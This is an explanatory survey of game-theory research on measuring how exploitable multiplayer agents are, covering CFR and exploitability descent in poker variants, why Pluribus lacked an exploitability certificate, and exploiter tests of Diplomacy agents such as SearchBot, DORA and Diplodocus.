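Since the gap is zero only at an equilibrium, one way to find an equilibrium is to reduce the gap step by step. Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues did this for two-player zero-sum games in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019). Each player repeatedly adjusts their strategy to do better against a worst-case opponent. Lockhart and colleagues proved that the exploitability of the latest strategies converges to zero, whereas the usual guarantees for CFR cover only the average over all rounds.

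Ganzfried's projected exploitability descent extends the idea to more players. Each iteration first computes a best response $b_j$ for every player $j$. It then treats these responses as fixed and works out how a small change in each player's strategy $x_i$ would affect the sum of the gains:

$$g_i = \sum_{j} \nabla_{x_i}\big[u_j(b_j, x_{-j}) - u_j(x)\big]$$

The algorithm adjusts each player's strategy slightly in the direction that lowers the sum of the gaps. The result may not be a valid probability distribution, so the algorithm replaces it with the nearest valid strategy before the next iteration. In a zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs add up to zero, so each player's strategy changes only to reduce what the other players could earn by best-responding.

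This method can stall. In the odd-one-out game, suppose the players choose heads with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and that heads is everyone's best response. NashConv is then

$$6(p_1+p_2+p_3) - 4(p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3) - 6$$

and its slope with respect to $p_1$ is $6 - 4(p_2+p_3)$. If everyone chooses heads three-quarters of the time, this slope is zero, and so are the other two. The algorithm would stay there, although NashConv is 0.75. A small random change would usually get it moving again, but a training run that has stopped improving has not necessarily reached an equilibrium.

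The products of probabilities in this formula make the stall possible. The gap has no such products in two-player constant-sum games or constant-sum polymatrix games, the cases in which *ApproxED* proves it convex. In these games, the players' current payoffs add up to a constant, and a player's payoff from any fixed reply is a weighted sum of the opponents' probabilities. The best-response payoff is the maximum of these sums, so it is convex. A convex function has no local minima or flat spots above its global minimum, so descent with suitable steps can reach an equilibrium from any starting point.

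In other games, results have to come from experiments. Ganzfried compared the method with CFR and fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the average of the others' past strategies. Both are guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but not in games with more players. In earlier experiments on multiplayer games written as tables, both had done poorly, though fictitious play did better than regret matching, the simpler method that CFR builds on.

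Every method started from uniformly random play and ran for 20,000 iterations. In five-card Kuhn poker, CFR did extremely well for the first several hundred iterations and then became much worse. Fictitious play also improved quickly but fluctuated. Descent was slower at first but improved almost steadily. Its final largest gain, 0.0016, was similar to that of fictitious play, and its final NashConv was clearly lower. With six cards, however, both CFR and fictitious play did better than descent throughout.

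The best results came from a hybrid that ran fictitious play for 1,000 iterations and then switched to descent. It brought both NashConv and the largest gain well below 0.0001. The descent phase started from the best profile fictitious play had found, not necessarily the last. Starting from the best profile makes sense whenever the gap can rise during training and takes little compute to check.

All these results come from one family of small games. Three-player Leduc poker is already too large for the current method, because the algorithm would have to store the whole game's sequence form in memory.

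### A failure that later experiments did not reproduce

Researchers believed for more than a decade that CFR could not find a good approximate equilibrium in three-player Leduc. The evidence came from Abou Risk and Szafron (2010), in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*, who extended both Kuhn and Leduc poker to three players. Their version of Leduc has eight cards, one private card per player, one shared card and two rounds of betting. They ran CFR for 100 million iterations and then computed how much a best response would earn in each seat, in antes per hand:

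| Three-player Leduc | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff with CFR's strategies | −0.243 | −0.196 | +0.440 |
| Payoff after switching to a best response | −0.125 | −0.066 | +0.551 |
| Gain | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.111 |

In three-player Kuhn poker the gains were below 0.005 in every seat. Abou Risk and Szafron concluded that CFR had found an approximate equilibrium in Kuhn but not in Leduc, and that their hope of finding one this way in more complex games had failed. Later papers cite the Leduc result as a 0.130-Nash equilibrium, using the largest of the three gains. Abou Risk and Szafron averaged the gains over the seats to get 0.120.

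MacQueen and Wright repeated the experiment in 2023 with OpenSpiel's implementation of CFR. They ran it 30 times from different random starting points, and after only 10,000 iterations no player in any run could gain more than 0.017. They also ran CFR+, a faster variant, 900 times for 1,000 iterations each. The largest gain in any of those runs was 0.013, a tenth of the 2010 figure.

MacQueen and Wright give no reason for the difference. It must come from the profile itself or some detail of the implementation, because errors in the earlier best responses cannot explain it. Abou Risk and Szafron also used CFR to find those responses, so the responses may have been imperfect, but they calculated the payoffs by going through the whole game tree. An imperfect response earns less than a perfect one, so the true gains in their profile were at least as large as those they reported.

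The newer result shows that CFR can get close to equilibrium in this game, but doesn't guarantee that it will in others. In Ganzfried's five-card Kuhn experiment, CFR moved away from equilibrium after a good start. The runs on Leduc also didn't all find the same equilibrium. MacQueen and Wright measured how differently the game ended under different CFR+ profiles, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). In each set of 30 profiles, the largest difference between any two was between 0.21 and 0.26.

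### Estimates from sampled games

When the game tree is too large to search completely, one can estimate payoffs from a sample of games. Computing the gap from the action that did best in the sample overstates it, because that action often did best by luck.

The coin-tossing equilibrium of the odd-one-out game shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose player 1 estimates the best-response payoff from a single round by looking at what the others chose and picking the better side. If the others made the same choice, matching them gives a payoff of 0. If they split, which happens half the time, either side gives 1. The estimate therefore averages 0.5, although no fixed choice earns more than 0 on average. Summed over the three players, the estimated NashConv averages 1.5, although its true value at an equilibrium is 0. The error shrinks as the sample grows, but an algorithm that minimises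 the gap estimated from small samples is not minimising the true gap.

*Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, by Gemp and colleagues, avoids this by replacing the maximum with a different loss. If a player uses every action with some probability in equilibrium, all of those actions earn the same payoff, so the loss adds up the squared differences between each action's payoff and the average over the player's actions. Multiplying the differences from two independent samples estimates these squares without bias. To handle equilibria in which players never use some actions, the method adds a small reward for randomness, which gives every action some probability but slightly changes the solution.

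For evaluation, a simpler remedy is to choose the response using one set of games and measure its payoff in another. The response is then a single fixed strategy. On average it cannot earn more than the true best response, so the result is a lower bound on the gain rather than an overestimate.

### Trained exploiters

A trained exploiter is a more powerful version of this idea. Researchers freeze the other players' strategies and train a new agent to score as highly as possible against them. For example, *NashPG* (2025), a paper on training agents for two-player games, reports exact gaps for small games such as Leduc, but for larger ones it uses an exploiter trained from scratch at each stage of the evaluation.

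The exploiter's gain is a lower bound on the best response's gain, because training may not find the best response. If an exploiter gains 0.2, a best response gains at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. But if the exploiter gains nothing, the original strategy may be close to a best response or the exploiter may not have learned enough. An exploiter can also earn less than the strategy it replaces, in which case the best available lower bound is zero because the player could keep the original strategy.

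How much an exploiter misses depends on the strategies it faces. Timbers and colleagues tested a learned exploiter on simple strategies for two-player Texas hold'em whose exact weaknesses they could calculate. They compared it with local best response, an older method that looks a short way ahead and uses a poker-specific rule to estimate the rest. The figures show how much of the true gap each method found:

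| Fixed strategy | Learned exploiter | Local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Acts at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Neither method was better overall. Because both give lower bounds, researchers can run several exploiters and keep the highest result for each seat.

With three or more players, NashConv requires a separate exploiter for every seat, and the sum of their gains is a lower bound on the true sum. The bound can be much looser in some seats than in others. Suppose two players could gain 0.10 and 0.14, and the exploiters find 99% of the first gain and 69% of the second. The measured gains are then 0.099 and 0.097, so the seat with the larger true gain appears to have the smaller one. The same thing can happen when researchers compare two training methods, because strategies that are harder to learn to exploit will get better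 scores. Timbers and colleagues consider the difficulty of learning an exploit useful in itself, but it does not measure the size of the gap.

More players also make the exploiter's task harder. The method of Timbers and colleagues searches ahead by sampling the opponent's hidden cards from their exact probabilities, given the opponent's strategy and the play so far. In Texas hold'em, one opponent can have 1,225 starting hands from the 50 unseen cards. Two opponents can have about 1.4 million combinations of hands, and the probability of each depends on both opponents' strategies.

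*ApproxED* also uses learned responses during training. Its first method trains a neural network that takes the current profile and produces a response for each player, while the profile changes to reduce what these responses gain. Its second method keeps several candidate responses per player and uses the best of them. This avoids a computationally intensive best-response calculation at every step. It also helps with a problem in simpler methods, which can cycle because they must relearn the responses whenever the strategies change. But the profile may end up exploiting weaknesses in the learned responses, so a small gain from them at the end of training is weak evidence that the true gap is small. A newly trained exploiter provides a more independent test.

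### Gaps within a restricted set of strategies

Some methods compute an exact gap, but only within a limited set of strategies. Double oracle methods, for instance, build this set much as JPSRO does, by adding best responses to an equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies found so far. A mixture counts as unexploitable in this smaller game if no strategy already in the set exploits it (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*).

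A gap measured in a restricted set of strategies can understate the true gap but never overstate it, because adding strategies never lowers a player's best-response gain. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the set contains only "always rock" and "always paper". Both players choosing paper is an equilibrium of this smaller game, with a gap of zero. Once scissors is available, each player can gain 1 by switching to it, so NashConv is 2.

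Simplifying a game can also hide profitable deviations. Poker programs often treat similar hands as identical, and a best response that has to do the same may miss a deviation that is profitable in the full game. Cutting off the search early and estimating the remaining payoffs can also hide deviations. Li and Huang warn that these estimates may be based on ways of continuing play that differ from the true best response.

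### Current limits

The largest exact calculations are for two-player games. Rudolph and colleagues released software for five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Their program generates payoffs on demand instead of storing them all, and in the board games it divides the 81 pairs of opening moves among parallel processes. The largest game, a form of Hex on a 3-by-3 board, has about 29 billion states, but the exact calculation takes only 30 to 90 seconds.

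| Game | Players | Size | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, four cards | 3 | 312 endings | About 0.003 seconds |
| Leduc poker | 3 | Eight cards, two betting rounds | About half a second |
| Kuhn poker, seven cards | 6 | 972,720 endings | 24 to 32 seconds |
| Hex with hidden moves, 3-by-3 board | 2 | 29 billion states, 27 million information sets | 30 to 90 seconds |
| Limit Texas hold'em | 2 | About $10^{14}$ decision points | Barely feasible |
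| No-limit Texas hold'em | 2 | About $10^{160}$ decision points | Infeasible |

The times for Kuhn and Leduc come from Li and Huang's experiments, and the assessments of Texas hold'em come from Timbers and colleagues. The times are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different programs and computers. Two-player software can also use shortcuts that nobody has yet built for most multiplayer games, so the multiplayer figures are not hard limits.

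Results from small games may not carry over to large ones. Rudolph and colleagues argue that games like Leduc test whether an algorithm can learn very precise probabilities for a few recurring situations. In a large game, an agent must play well in a vast number of situations it never met in training. Using exact exploitability checks for larger games, they compared seven training algorithms over 7,000 runs. General-purpose learning methods did at least as well as the specialised game-theoretic ones, which many researchers had thought necessary.

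Full multiplayer poker is too large for any of these calculations. Abou Risk and Szafron counted about $10^{24}$ game states in three-player limit hold'em, a million times as many as in the two-player game. They simplified it until hands were classed only as above or below average in each betting round, and the tree still took up more than 32 gigabytes. Finding best responses even in a simplified game would have required a separate CFR run of several months for each seat. They instead ranked their programs by playing them against other programs for more than a million hands per match-up.

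## Why could Pluribus not be certified as unexploitable?

Pluribus is a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet any number of their remaining chips. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook AI Research, and in 2019 it beat a group of elite professionals. Neither their paper nor its supplement gives an exploitability or NashConv figure. Computing one was infeasible, and even a NashConv of zero would not have shown that Pluribus was safe against every group of opponents.

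### How Pluribus plays

Pluribus starts from a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game that Brown and Sandholm computed in advance through self-play. They used Monte Carlo CFR, a version of CFR that samples hands instead of going through the whole game tree on each iteration. The computation took eight days on one server and cost about $144 in rented computing time.

The full game is far too large for this, so Brown and Sandholm simplified it. The blueprint considers at most 14 raise sizes at any decision. After the first betting round, it sorts all combinations of private and shared cards into 200 groups per round and plays every hand in a group identically. In the second round, the average group contains 6,434 situations. Even this simplified game has about 665 million betting sequences, and training reached only 62% of them.

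Pluribus relies on the blueprint mainly in the first betting round. After that, it uses a form of subgame resolving to search for a better strategy for its current situation. If more than two players are still in the hand at the start of the second round, searching to the end of the game would take too long, so Pluribus stops the search early and estimates what would happen after that point.

A single estimate would be misleading in a game with hidden information. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a rock-paper-scissors player who writes down a choice first and looks only one move ahead. If the player assumes that the opponent will choose all three actions equally often, every choice appears to be worth 0, so always choosing rock seems as good as anything else, even though an opponent who noticed would switch to paper.

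Pluribus therefore lets each remaining player choose among four ways of continuing the hand. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. Each biased version multiplies the probability of the favoured action by five and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, the fold-biased version folds 56% of the time. A strategy that works against only one of the four continuations does badly in the search because opponents can pick another, but real opponents have far more than four options.

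### The matches against professionals

Brown and Sandholm did not claim that Pluribus had reached an equilibrium. They wrote that their algorithms are not guaranteed to find one with more than two players, and that playing one might not be wise anyway. Their goal was a program that consistently defeats human opponents, including elite professionals. They tested it in two formats, with results in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

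| Format | Hands | Pluribus's average margin | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals and one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| One professional and five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if Pluribus were only breaking even. Thirteen professionals took turns in the first format, while Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each in the second. A third player in the second format, Linus Loeliger, finished too late for the paper. Facebook AI reports that he lost 5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 10 thousandths, so his result is compatible with breaking even or winning slightly.

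The size of the advantage is also uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from about −1 to 97. The professionals happened to play 13 extra hands, which Brown and Sandholm left out. Including them would have raised the average from 47.7 to 50.9.

These figures depend on a correction for luck called AIVAT. Suppose Pluribus chooses action $a^*$ at random from its strategy $\sigma$ and ends up winning $\hat v$. If $\tilde v(a)$ is an estimate of what each action is worth, AIVAT replaces $\hat v$ with

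$$\hat v - \tilde v(a^*) + \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\tilde v(a)$$

The last two terms cancel on average because Pluribus picks each action with probability $\sigma(a)$. Poor estimates therefore make the result noisier but do not bias it toward either side. AIVAT treats the deal of the cards the same way.

*Playing the Player* (Paterson and Sanders, 2025) objects that the published hands show a net loss for Pluribus before the AIVAT correction. It describes AIVAT as a score for how closely the program followed a theoretically perfect strategy, but AIVAT estimates the actual win rate, and the formula above contains no comparison with a perfect strategy. According to Brown and Sandholm, AIVAT reduces the variance by a factor of about nine, so the uncorrected result would have a standard error of about 75. A program with a true win rate of 48 would then show a loss over 10,000 hands about a quarter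 of the time.

The evidence that Pluribus was better than these professionals is reasonably good. Paterson and Sanders argue that 10,000 hands are too few and that 50,000 is a sensible minimum, but reducing the variance by a factor of nine makes 10,000 hands about as informative as 90,000 uncorrected ones.

### Why the win rate does not bound the worst case

The match with five copies of Pluribus comes close to testing the best-response gain. If six copies play each other and rotate seats, each averages zero, so when a professional replaces one copy, the professional's average result is the gain from that single-player deviation. To reduce noise, Brown and Sandholm also replayed each hand with a copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted its result. But the best-response gain is the most that any strategy could win, and this experiment tried only three people, none of whom came out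 ahead. Their results leave the lower bound on the gain at zero, as a trained exploiter's failure would.

The copies could not collude deliberately. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy, does not adapt to what it observes, and does not know who its opponents are, so a copy could not recognise another copy and favour it. Five copies are still not equivalent to five unrelated players, because copies that share an equilibrium can, without communicating, win against a newcomer who has learned a different one, as in the odd-one-out game.

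The match with five professionals changes every seat except one, so it is closer to a test of vulnerability. Apart from sampling error, it gives

$$\min_{\sigma_{-1}} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_{-1}) \;\le\; u_1(\sigma_1, \text{the professionals}) \approx 48$$

where $\sigma_1$ is Pluribus's strategy. The win rate is thus an upper limit on what Pluribus can guarantee itself. The true worst case could be far lower, and adding more opponents to the experiment could only bring the limit down.

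Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested the leading two-player no-limit poker programs with local best response, which looks a short way ahead for profitable replies. The programs' results against each other differed by only tiny fractions of a blind per hand, but they lost several blinds per hand against local best response. Schmid notes that all of them were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

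The main cause was how these programs handled bets they had not trained on. Suppose the pot is 100 and a program has trained only against a bet of 100, to which it folds half the time. An opponent who bluffs with 100 breaks even, winning the pot half the time and losing the bet the other half. If the opponent bets 75 instead and the program treats it as 100, the bluff wins 100 half the time and loses 75 the other half, for an average profit of 12.5.

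Pluribus is better protected against this trick. It rounds bets only in the first betting round, and after that it adds any unfamiliar bet to its model and searches again. The results for the older programs therefore do not show that Pluribus has a weakness of the same size. However, a program can evidently win matches for years even when a simple method could take several blinds per hand from it.

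Brown and Sandholm point out that Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the professionals did not find a weakness they could exploit. They knew which player was the program and could take as long as they liked over each decision. But the rules barred them from using software, and they earned more by winning from any player at the table, not just Pluribus.

They also had little feedback. The participant who played the most hands, 9,121, had a standard error of 86 thousandths of a big blind per hand, even after a modest correction for luck. With that much noise, a strategy that gained 50 thousandths per hand would take more than 100,000 hands to stand out clearly in a player's results. A professional might still spot a weakness by reasoning about individual hands, but a computer could search for one much more systematically.

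### Obstacles to a certificate

The missing convergence guarantee was the least serious obstacle. Measuring a strategy's exploitability can replace a proof of convergence, as it did for Cepheus in two-player limit hold'em, and algorithms without a guarantee can still do well. In *When Are We Near Nash?*, Li and Huang (2026) report that an algorithm related to CFR reduced the most any player could gain by deviating in three-player Leduc poker to about a millionth of a payoff unit.

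Pluribus's exploitability could not be measured because the game was too large. Computing an exact best response is infeasible even in two-player no-limit hold'em, and a best response computed within the simplified game would miss the deviations that the simplified game leaves out.

Pluribus's full strategy is also not stored anywhere, which makes certification harder. The blueprint is a table, but the program computes its probabilities for most decisions during the hand, taking between 1 and 33 seconds per search. A best-response calculation needs these probabilities for every situation that could arise. At 10 seconds each, a million situations would take about 116 days on one machine, and the game has vastly more than a million. Training an exploiter would be more practical but still slow. Pluribus takes about 20 seconds per hand when playing copies of itself, so a million training hands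 would take about 230 days on one machine, although many machines could share the work.

Testing only the blueprint would not solve this problem, because search can make a strategy more exploitable. Pluribus guesses which cards its opponents hold by assuming that they acted as it would have in their place. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe search. They acknowledge that it has no guarantee even with two players and sometimes produces highly exploitable strategies. They chose it because it tends to win more in matches than the safe alternatives and is about four times faster, and they reduced the risk by always restarting the search from the beginning of the current betting round.

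Pluribus plays the last strategy its search produces instead of the average over all iterations, because the average retains some poor actions. Brown and Sandholm write that this could increase exploitability, but that in practice the strategy is too unpredictable for anyone to exploit. They give no measurement to support this.

Researchers can measure the effect of search in small games. Li and Huang refined strategies for three-player poker with a method that weights possible hands as Pluribus does. In Kuhn poker, 20% of the updates raised the largest gain by more than 0.02 antes, compared with 2% in Leduc. These figures do not apply to six-player hold'em, but they show that a good score for a blueprint would not establish whether the program that actually plays is unexploitable.

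Outsiders could not attempt any of these tests because Brown and Sandholm did not release the code. They said that because people play poker for money, the risk of releasing it outweighed the benefits. They published pseudocode for the main components, from which others could build a similar program, but Pluribus might not share that program's weaknesses and might have others.

More computing power and access to the code could have overcome these practical problems and produced a NashConv score. But even a score of zero would not have limited how much Pluribus could lose if opponents changed their play. This is true for all 31 possible groups of opponents at a six-player table, from a single player to all five. Three-player Kuhn poker shows that the losses are not limited even when only one opponent changes.

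Colluding opponents would also undermine the assumption behind Pluribus's search. Two players who secretly share their cards, or who take turns raising to drive a third player out, are not acting as Pluribus would with either hand alone. The experiments don't show how much Pluribus would lose to colluders, because Brown and Sandholm asked the professionals not to collude, in keeping with the rules of poker.

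### Is beating strong players the right standard?

Brown and Sandholm argue that game theory offers no convincing target for games like six-player poker. If each player computes an equilibrium separately, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium, as in the Lemonade Stand Game, and no other solution concept has clearly overcome this problem. A match at least tests the complete program in the real game, including its search and its handling of unusual bets. The matches lasted for days because, according to Facebook AI, programs for other games have sometimes started well and then lost once people discovered their weaknesses.

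Results for two-player programs partly support this position. A player who folds every hand has a smaller worst-case loss than the best programs of 2016, yet loses to all of them. Anyone choosing a program to play ordinary poker would be right to look at its match results first.

The standard's weakness is that it depends on who is playing. Brown and Sandholm mention programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 that beat top players and later lost to people with more experience against them. They suggest that the programs lost because their training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Pluribus's six-player training also lacked that guarantee, and no group of professionals has had years to practise against it.

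The standard also suits some uses better than others. Facebook AI suggests that the techniques could help with fraud prevention and cybersecurity, where attackers pick their targets, use software to look for weaknesses and often work together. A good average against opponents who did none of these things is weak evidence of how a system would perform against such attackers.

### Later work on six-player poker

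Researchers have continued to test multiplayer poker programs mostly by measures other than exploitability. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) scores programs for three to six players by how often they agree with a reference strategy. The reference strategy estimates a hand's chance of beating several opponents by raising its chance of beating one to the power of the number of opponents, so a hand that beats one opponent 60% of the time is estimated to beat five about 8% of the time. This treats the opponents' hands as independent and ignores that players who stay in the pot usually have better cards. A program could score perfectly and still have all the reference strategy's weaknesses.

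*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) ranks language models in six-player hold'em by their average winnings. Each model also played 100 two-player hands against Slumbot, an older champion program. A model with 1.7 billion parameters won 2.8 big blinds per hand, while the much larger GPT-5 won 0.1. The gap probably reflects luck more than skill. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) uses AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck, but it covers only two-player poker and scores programs by their results against a single proprietary opponent.

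As of November 2026, Li and Huang write that multiplayer poker has no solution comparable to the one for two-player limit hold'em. They propose a safety check for multiplayer search, but it does not yet cover searches that stop before the end of the game, as Pluribus's searches often do.

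## How exploitable have other multiplayer agents proved to be?

Much of the evidence from games too large to compute exploitability exactly comes from Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. Programs trained to exploit Diplomacy agents have scored three to four times an equal share of the points. Some agents also play well with copies of themselves but badly with unfamiliar agents, a separate weakness that exploiter tests can miss.

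### Two tests with seven players

In Diplomacy, players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to control more than half of them wins. Everyone writes orders for their units in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. All units are equally strong, so a unit can drive out a defender only with support from another unit, which may belong to another player. Players therefore need allies, although only one of them can win. Most research uses the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and can only signal through their moves.

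If nobody wins, a common rule divides the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each player controls. The scores add up to 100%, so seven equally strong players average 14.3% each.

Researchers use two main tests. In one, a single exploiter plays against six copies of the agent. If the exploiter averages a score of $s$ across the seven seats, the average best-response gain is at least $s - 1/7$, and NashConv is at least $7s - 1$. The maximum NashConv is 6, which would mean that a single exploiter could always win from any seat.

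In the other test, the agent plays against six opponents of a different kind. Like Pluribus's win rate, the result is an upper limit on what the agent can guarantee itself.

### One exploiter against six copies

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) developed agents by repeatedly searching for good replies to earlier versions of the agents and training a neural network to imitate those replies. The search is approximate. It samples candidate moves, tries each against sampled moves by the other six players, and estimates the value of the resulting positions.

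The same search can act as an exploiter. The strongest exploiters that Anthony and colleagues describe in their main results won 48% of the time against six copies. (Their scoring differs slightly from the rule above: a winner gets everything, and the survivors share equally if time runs out.) The result depended heavily on how much the exploiter knew. For one agent, trained to reply to its own latest version, the exploiters gained the following over an equal share, in percentage points:

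| Exploiter | 1 sample of opponents' moves | 2 samples | 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses human-like moves and another agent's position estimates | 0.8 | 6.3 | 12.9 |
| Also uses the agent's own moves, with its own estimates | 16.0 | 25.1 | 34.1 |

All six figures are lower bounds on the same agent's exploitability. The first alone would suggest that the agent is almost unexploitable. Even the last may be well below the true gain, since the figures were still rising with the number of samples.

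Anthony and colleagues warn that agents could score well on the weaker test without being good at Diplomacy. The agents could all play prearranged moves and unite against anyone who deviates. The best-response gains might then really be small, but the agents could be helpless among players who did not know the arrangement.

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, tested the agent SearchBot against humans and trained agents that tried to exploit it. SearchBot starts from a blueprint trained to imitate human play in about 46,000 online games. Each turn, it searches for an equilibrium among the most likely moves, assuming that everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards.

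The human exploiters were the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. They played 35 games against each of three agents, including DipNet, an earlier program that also imitates people:

| Six copies of | Experts' average score | Trained exploiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% | |
| SearchBot's blueprint | 22.5% | At least 54% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% | At least 42%, against a clone |

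SearchBot takes at least a minute per turn, which made it too slow to train an exploiter against. Gray and colleagues instead trained a faster network to imitate it and exploited this clone. They consider SearchBot almost certainly less exploitable than the clone, so the 42% measured against the clone is not a lower bound on SearchBot's exploitability.

"Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search" describes SearchBot as unexploitable by expert humans, but experts can miss large weaknesses. Against the blueprint, they scored 8 percentage points above an equal share, while the trained exploiter scored 40 points above it. The experts also had little chance to learn, because they played only five games per seat. A year later, another program that had not been trained to exploit SearchBot scored 36.3% against six copies of it, so SearchBot's average best-response gain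 is at least about 22 percentage points.

Gray and colleagues also measured the gap within a single turn, and SearchBot's search brought it close to zero. But this measurement includes only the moves that the search considers and assumes blueprint play afterwards, so it is consistent with a large gap in the full game.

Diplomacy scores are usually averaged over all seats, which can hide a weakness in one of them. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) addresses this for Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training a separate exploiter for each position in the bidding. The exploiters won about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, and less against later versions. The decline suggests self-play made Solly less exploitable, although its weaknesses may also have become harder for exploiters to learn.

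### Why DORA did well among its copies and badly among strangers

SearchBot's blueprint comes from human games, whereas *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. In the first test of the method, on a two-player version of Diplomacy with France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck.

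DORA beat the best humans in a two-player zero-sum game, the setting where self-play has its strongest theoretical support, but it was still highly exploitable. One trained exploiter won 77.0% of its games against DORA, and another, which started from DORA's own networks, won 90.5%. Bakhtin and colleagues note that exploiting a fixed agent is much easier than being hard to exploit, because an exploiter does not need to balance its own probabilities.

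For the seven-player game, they trained a new DORA and compared it with SearchBot and with an agent called HumanDNVI-NPU. The latter also improves through self-play, but it starts from human games and keeps choosing its candidate moves from a network that imitates people. Each row of the table shows one pair of agents, with each taking a turn as the outsider:

| Agent A | Agent B | A's score among six Bs | B's score among six As |
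|---|---|---|---|
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA | HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

In the first row, HumanDNVI-NPU does better in both directions, so it is stronger than SearchBot. In the other rows, whichever agent is alone scores below 14.3%. A difference in strength cannot explain this, especially in the last row, where the two agents differ only in the random seeds used in training.

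Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to incompatible equilibria, the equilibrium selection problem described earlier. When two players attack a third, one has to move in while the other supports that exact move. If both move in or both give support, the attack fails. Either division of roles works if both players follow it, so an agent trained by self-play has no reason to learn the one that other players use. Six copies of DORA have learned the same conventions and can cooperate without talking. A lone DORA among six SearchBots gives support that doesn't match its neighbours' moves and makes moves that rely on support it doesn't get.

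Three human experts later reviewed DORA's games against people without knowing which agent was which. One noted that DORA seemed not to allow for vindictiveness and, as Turkey, repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. Another observed that it attacked too many players at once and turned them against it. These habits may have done little harm when DORA played copies of itself. But the experts also saw plain tactical blunders, so conventions probably do not account for all of its poor results.

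None of the outsiders scored above 14.3% against six DORAs, so these matches give no evidence of a profitable deviation. But none of the outsiders had trained to exploit DORA, so the matches do not show that it was close to an equilibrium either. The two-player result suggests that a dedicated exploiter might have done much better.

### Staying close to human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tried to keep the benefits of self-play without losing human conventions. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that each player maximises

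$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $\pi$ is the strategy profile, $\tau_i$ is a strategy that imitates human players, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far player $i$'s strategy departs from it. A large $\lambda$ keeps play close to the human pattern, while a small one lets the player pursue a higher score. Diplodocus models the others as a mixture of players with different values of $\lambda$, but uses a small value for its own moves.

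An equilibrium with this penalty can have a positive NashConv in the original game. A player who switches to a move $a$ that people choose with probability $\tau_i(a)$ incurs a penalty of $\lambda \ln(1/\tau_i(a))$. The equilibrium rules out only deviations that gain less than they add in penalties, so the player could gain up to this amount in the original game by switching. A larger $\lambda$ keeps players closer to human play but can leave much larger gains from deviating. For a move that people choose once in a thousand turns, the limit on the gain is 0.69 of the game's total points when $\lambda$ is 0.1, but only 0.0007 when $\lambda$ is 0.0001.

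Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Each game had one agent and six people, and each agent played 50 games:

| Agent | Average score against people | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, closer to human play | 27% | 4 points |
| Diplodocus, further from human play | 26% | 4 points |
| A best response to imitated human play | 23% | 4 points |
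| DORA | 13% | 3 points |

The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of anyone who played more than two games. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that this does not prove Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than the third agent. In a separate test against a varied population of programs, the two versions scored 28% and 29%, compared with 18% for the best-response agent and 13% for DORA.

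These results show that Diplodocus cooperates much better with people than DORA does, but they are weaker evidence about its worst-case performance because the tournament limited attacks on the agent. Players knew that each game included an AI but not which player it was. Bakhtin and colleagues kept the agent anonymous partly so that the humans would not join forces to eliminate it, and paid participants by the hour to discourage collusion. One of the experts thought that the version that played less like a human changed alliances predictably enough that someone might exploit it.

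Cicero (2022) plays full Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it in 40 games of an online league (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

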